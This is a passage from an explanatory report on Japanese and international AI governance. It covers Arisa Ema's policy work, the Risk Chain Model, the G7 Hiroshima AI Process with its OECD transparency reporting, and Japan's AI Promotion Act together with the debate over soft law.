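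No published study was found that compares the Risk Chain Model with a checklist or any other method used separately. The study group came closest when it worked on a hiring case with the technology company Fujitsu, whose *AI Ethics Impact Assessment Casebook* describes an assessment that uses checklist items drawn from ethics guidelines. According to the institute's webinar report *富士通 AI 倫理影響評価(AIEIA)との合同ケース検討* (2022), the aim was to combine the two methods and see how they could support each other.

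Such a comparison would not be difficult. Researchers could give similar teams an early description of a service that later failed, and have each team use the Risk Chain Model, a checklist or an ordinary discussion to list the risks. They could then count how many of the later problems each team had predicted. The teams would need to be unfamiliar with the service. The comparison would only test how well teams list risks, but it would separate the effect of the model from the effect of a good conversation.

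### Generative AI and agents

Searches in English and Japanese found no version, case or evaluation of the model from 2024 to 2026 that covers generative AI or AI agents. The newest publication found was Ito and Ito's 2024 article, which appeared in a special issue on generative AI but reports the 2022 training trial.

Defining a service's aims, as the Institute for Future Initiatives' 2021 guide requires, is harder with generative AI. A hiring model returns a pass or a fail, so the company can set a target and test the results. In its guide to safety evaluation, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, the Japan AI Safety Institute points out that generative AI has a very wide range of inputs and outputs, and that people may use a system for much broader purposes than its designers intended. A company can still define the purpose of a customer-service chatbot, but it can't list everything customers will ask.

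The guide also expects the people running a service to know what data the model learned from and to be able to retrain it. According to AIST (2026), a Japanese national research institute, companies now often get a general-purpose model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of building one for a particular use. They then have to add protection around the model, such as software that checks inputs and outputs, and may be unable to use controls such as correcting the training data. This makes Matsumoto and Ema's argument about sharing work between firms more relevant, but a company may have little power to make a large overseas supplier accept a duty.

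AI agents also challenge the guide's reliance on a person making the final decision. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese foundation for the information economy, explains in *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* that agents plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, while the person may see only the result. A recruiter can reject the AI's advice before it affects an applicant, but an agent might search the web, choose a product and buy it before anyone checks its work.

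A company could still draw a risk chain for this agent, with a spending limit, a log of its actions and a person who approves each payment. The company would have to require approval before the purchase and decide which other actions need it. If the agent asks for approval too often, it saves little work and people may start approving requests without reading them.

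## From company practice to national and international policy

A company using the Risk Chain Model still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ema has also worked on the wider rules that could guide such decisions, as a government adviser and through her own research and events. In Japan these rules have mostly been soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and standards that are not legally binding.

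### Ema's policy roles

Online profiles list many policy positions for Ema, but the profiles are undated and don't always agree. The World Health Organization's *Professor Arisa Ema* says she is a member of the council that wrote Japan's 2019 AI principles, while the World Economic Forum describes her as a former member. Only her place on the government's current expert panel is supported by recent, dated evidence.

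| Body | What it produced | Ema's role |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | Ethical guidelines (2017) | Member in undated profiles |
| Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) | Past member |
| AI Strategy Council, formed in May 2023 | Interim report (February 2025) that led to an AI law | Past member |
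| UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI | Final report (September 2024) | Past member |
| AI strategy expert panel, which first met in September 2025 | Advice on the national AI plan | Current member, present in June 2026 |

The Social Principles set out three basic values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles on matters such as privacy, security and fair competition. The UN body called for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Ema shared responsibility for these documents as a member of the groups that wrote them, but membership lists don't show which ideas came from her.

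In June 2025, the science and technology minister told the AI Strategy Council that the AI bill had followed from the council's interim report, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Ema is not on the attendance list for that meeting.

Her contribution to the expert panel is clearer, because the Cabinet Office's minutes summarise each member's remarks. At its first meeting, the panel discussed an outline of the AI Basic Plan, a national strategy to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Ema wanted to add the word "trustworthy". She also asked for the plan to protect vulnerable people from biased systems and to recognise each person's dignity, since AI can help people live independently and stay connected to society. The outline also covered military and security uses of AI. She said Japan had not discussed these enough and called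 for an open debate.

By June 2026 the AI minister was using "trustworthy AI" to describe the main theme of public comments on the revised plan. This doesn't prove that Ema's suggestion had an effect, since another panel member, the law professor Naoto Ikegai, had used the same phrase at the first meeting.

According to the June 2026 minutes, Ema thought the draft plan barely mentioned accountability. She pressed the government to settle who is responsible for what, including in civil claims, so that no gaps remained. She also asked for a clear commitment to dialogue with citizens, who had raised concerns about human rights and the environment. The government's strategies for particular industries seemed to her to lean towards economic growth, and she wanted fairness and justice to count alongside productivity in public services and care.

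The panel is not well placed to hold that dialogue, because seven of its 16 members come from companies and none represents a consumer group, a trade union or a patients' organisation.

### Three problems in AI governance

In March 2023 Ema published a working paper, *AIガバナンスの課題と展望* ("Challenges and prospects for AI governance"), about three problems she considered widely recognised but unsolved.

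One problem is how to turn principles into practice. Published AI principles tend to agree on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but there are so many tools for applying them that companies don't know which to use. A supplier may need a different method for each customer. Ema also warns that requiring every company to have internal auditors and a complaints desk would favour large firms. If products with AI took longer to approve, some companies might claim that theirs contained no AI and were just slightly improved versions of existing products.

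The agreement on values is also less universal than it looks. Ema cites a speaker at a webinar on Africa who said that Western norms stress individual autonomy, while in some African cultures the community, perhaps through its chief, may decide about marriage, business or medical treatment.

Another problem is how people and machines should work together. When AI only advises, Ema wants a person to be able to supervise and override it. When it acts by itself, people can monitor it, pause it or check the results afterwards. She doesn't think one rule can cover every field, but she recommends shared classifications, like the levels engineers use to describe how much of the driving a car does itself, which would give people in different countries a common basis for discussion.

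The last problem is a clash between software culture and safety culture. Software companies often treat a product as a permanent trial version, which they release early and keep correcting. In medicine and transport, even small faults may be unacceptable, and products go through long testing before release. An AI system that keeps learning after release fits badly into this safety culture, because new data may be wrong or skewed and nobody may have time to check it.

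Ema doubts that laws could change as quickly as the technology, since everyone would have to keep adapting to them. She therefore regards non-binding frameworks and tools as one answer to rapid change. In her account of safety culture, however, she accepts that people trust some technologies because their makers are slow and careful. In those fields, speed is a weaker reason to prefer non-binding frameworks and tools.

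### Interoperability and the G7

Much of the working paper is about interoperability, which here means that different national rules can still work together. For example, two countries might both require a risk assessment for hiring software but set different limits on its use. If they share definitions and accept the same documents, a developer can do one assessment and then add whatever each country requires.

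In March 2023, Ema moderated a seminar on the subject whose speakers included Karine Perset, head of the AI unit at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Institute for Future Initiatives reports that Perset saw interoperability as a way to reduce the burden on the people applying the rules and make the rules easier to enforce. But interoperability can't settle disagreements about values. If one country bans a use of AI that another allows, shared forms won't help a company sell a product for that use in the country that bans it.

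That month the institute also published *AIガバナンス協調への道筋* ("A path to AI governance coordination"), its proposals for the G7 summit that Japan was about to host. Ema compiled the paper with a research assistant. The project team had interviewed nearly 40 experts and held a roundtable.

The paper proposes two principles for the G7. Countries should uphold the human rights and democratic values that existing AI principles share, and they should respect the institutions and culture of each place and field in which people use AI. It also proposes four areas for cooperation:

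- international standards for assessing and managing risk, along with shared records of good practice and incidents;
- research and policy on how people and AI work together;
- education for AI users and for people who work in AI governance;
- forums where stakeholders can respond quickly to new technology.

According to an added note on generative AI, very strict early rules could keep small companies out and leave a few large ones in control.

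In the working paper, Ema writes that once the contributors had settled the main content, they added "as far as possible" in two places, including the proposal that countries adopt international standards. She considers the phrase important because no country can impose its standards on the others. It also lets each government decide how much is possible.

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an international framework for AI governance, at the summit two months later. There is no evidence that the institute's paper led them to do so. Several of the seminar's speakers also wanted Japan to use its presidency to make national rules compatible.

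### What companies and officials wanted

Ema ran a networking event for companies the day after the 2023 roundtable. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, participants thought Japanese companies often didn't know which department should lead on AI governance. Some suggested that the risk, AI and data science teams share the job, and others thought the audit department was key. Participants also worried about the cost for small firms and said one company could achieve little without its suppliers and customers. They had not agreed on what would count as successful governance.

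Masashi Mima of Hitachi Consulting pointed out that testing an AI interview system for unconscious bias may require sensitive data about applicants, and asked whether a company should request it. Ema closed by complaining that none of the event's presenters was a woman, and told the participants to practise fairness as well as talk about it.

Officials were more open to legislation at the next event, in March 2024. Shoji Watanabe of the Cabinet Office said Japan had relied on soft law while the European Union was introducing binding rules and the United States was requiring reports on some large models. He asked whether Japan could really do nothing. Akiko Murakami, the first head of the Japan AI Safety Institute, wanted to consider a system for approving the bodies that certify private companies' AI.

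The Institute for Future Initiatives also records that several participants thought Japanese companies wanted assurance that they would be safe if they followed certain steps. Others thought this was the wrong attitude. The companies' wish is understandable, but flexible guidance can't fully satisfy it, because a company that has to judge its own risks is left unsure whether it has done enough.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process

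HAIP includes a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as identifying risks, publishing a system's limitations and protecting personal data. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish voluntary reports on these practices through the OECD. Ema wrote *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a guide to preparing these reports, with Fumiko Kudo of the University of Osaka and Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University.

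The handbook's questionnaire has 39 items in 7 sections, which cover risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, organisational governance, ways to identify AI-generated content, research and investment, and benefits to people and the world.

The OECD designed the framework for developers of advanced AI, but companies whose services use other firms' models can also report. By November 2025, 24 organisations from eight countries had reported. Nine were Japanese, including NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank, and seven were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others included a Korean preparatory school. Meta and the Chinese developers had not reported.

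Ema and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a coordinator or team that can work with both managers and technical staff.
2. Collect existing documents, then decide who the report is for and whether it covers a model, a service or the whole organisation.
3. Find out what information is missing, who has it and who must approve the answers.
4. Hold meetings to agree on the text and obtain approval.
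5. Submit the report to the OECD online.
6. Update it every year, showing what has improved.

A worksheet gives sample answers based on earlier reports. Ema and colleagues tell companies that have not taken a measure to write "Not yet implemented" and explain why, instead of leaving a blank. They value this candour over perfection because they see the report as a way to start a conversation and track improvement, not to rank companies. Admitting a gap can also help other companies with the same problem. If reporting required a perfect system, small companies would probably stay away.

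This reasoning depends on readers rewarding honesty. A company that admits a weakness may look worse than one that hides it, and readers can't easily tell whether a company that reports few problems is careful or just not disclosing them. KDDI's account in the handbook shows another difficulty. The telecoms company used generative AI to draft its answers from information it had already published, and staff then checked them. This saves time and protects secrets, but public documents are unlikely to reveal weaknesses that a company has not yet disclosed.

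The handbook's evidence of benefits comes from interviews with companies that chose to report. Preferred Networks, a relatively small model developer, said reporting helped it win clients' trust and gave its sales teams clearer material. Rakuten said its staff gained a shared vocabulary. These benefits are plausible, but none of the companies measured them, and a company that regretted reporting would have had little reason to contribute to the handbook. Rakuten also gave the three authors a technology award in the month the handbook came out.

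Ema and colleagues also identify faults in the framework. Questions overlapped, developers and service providers had to answer the same ones, and readers could no longer see an old report once a company updated it. The OECD fixed some of these problems in version 2.0, launched in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler, separates model developers, application developers and deployers, and covers AI agents. Microsoft had suggested the same three-way split in the handbook, but the OECD also ran a pilot in seven countries, so it is hard to say how much the handbook influenced the changes.

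The latest count, from the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), is 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Organisations had published 25 reports in 2025. Some may have reported in both years, so the two figures can't be added to get a total number of organisations. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, so over a third of them had apparently not reported by September.

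The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. A regulator could use these figures from the new reports to see where guidance is missing.

### The AI Promotion Act

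Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Act is binding but leaves most of the detail to soft law. It requires the government to produce the AI Basic Plan and guidelines for the proper use of AI. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the Act sets no fines.

Ema and colleagues link their handbook to Article 13, the basis for the guidelines, and write that the government plans to align the guidelines with HAIP. A company that has prepared a HAIP report should therefore find the guidelines easier to follow. But according to the OECD's disclaimer, taking part in HAIP does not count as complying with any other framework.

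The government has moved quickly since the Act took effect. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to add investment targets, regulatory reforms and plans for training and data to the new Basic Plan by the following summer. The public had five days in June 2026 to comment on the revision and submitted about 9,000 comments. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the expert panel, suspected that bots had written many of them. The minister planned to complete the revision in early July, and the panel's chair announced a new working group on AI rules as the risks grew.

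Five days is very little time for the dialogue with citizens that Ema requested. Even if people wrote all the comments, a large number of them doesn't show that officials discussed anything with the public.

### The dispute over soft law

Supporters of soft law argue that it can keep up with technology and that companies know their own systems best. Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, told the expert panel in September 2025 that laws and guidelines might arrive too late, so companies should build their own governance. Miho Naganuma of NEC wanted rules that worked without burdening businesses, and supported basing Japan's guidelines on HAIP. Both companies had filed HAIP reports and have an interest in light rules. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, said that law usually follows new technology and that this is not always bad, because contracts, technical measures and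 the courts can deal with some problems better than new legislation.

The claim about speed is only partly right. G7 leaders launched HAIP in May 2023, the same month that Japan formed its AI Strategy Council. The first HAIP reports and the AI Promotion Act both came about two years later. Soft law has been easier to revise. The OECD added questions about AI agents to the reporting framework 15 months after opening it. Soft law has also attracted small organisations, including a micro-enterprise that checks what each of its AI tools could do without human action.

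Three other experts want firmer rules, though none of them proposed abolishing soft law. At the same panel meeting, Ikegai called for a specific code of conduct for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. He wanted it to draw on HAIP and the EU's code, and he favoured combining legal duties with industry rules. Fukuoka asked the government to discuss third-party certification and suggested a compensation fund for people harmed by AI. At the 2023 seminar, David Leslie of Britain's Alan Turing Institute had objected that OpenAI was making users responsible for its technology, and he wanted policymakers to act before problems occurred.

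HAIP's design partly supports their concerns. A company chooses which model or service to report on, so it can describe the one it manages best. There is no formal audit, which Ema and colleagues present as an advantage for small firms, so nobody has to verify the answers. If a company leaves its report unchanged for over a year, the OECD may remove the report from its website, but this is a mild penalty because reporting is voluntary. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* adds that being listed by the OECD is not an endorsement or a certification. A customer who treats it as one could be badly misled.

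Weak rules can also discourage companies from using AI. Fukuoka told the panel in June 2026 that Japanese companies were holding back from using AI agents because nobody knew who would be liable when something went wrong. Naganuma, who had defended voluntary improvement, also called the division of responsibility an urgent problem for industry.

Ema's position lies between the two camps. She supports soft law as a way for companies to manage changing risks, and much of her recent work is on voluntary reporting. But she has also told the government to leave no gaps in responsibility, which voluntary reports alone can't ensure. In her slides for Japan's communications ministry, *AIガバナンス 原則から実践へ* ("AI governance: from principles to practice"), Ema gives public bodies the job of making binding and non-binding rules, investigating accidents and protecting whistleblowers, and private organisations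 the job of providing standards, audits and insurance. HAIP supplies the public reports for such a system but has no auditors or accident investigators.
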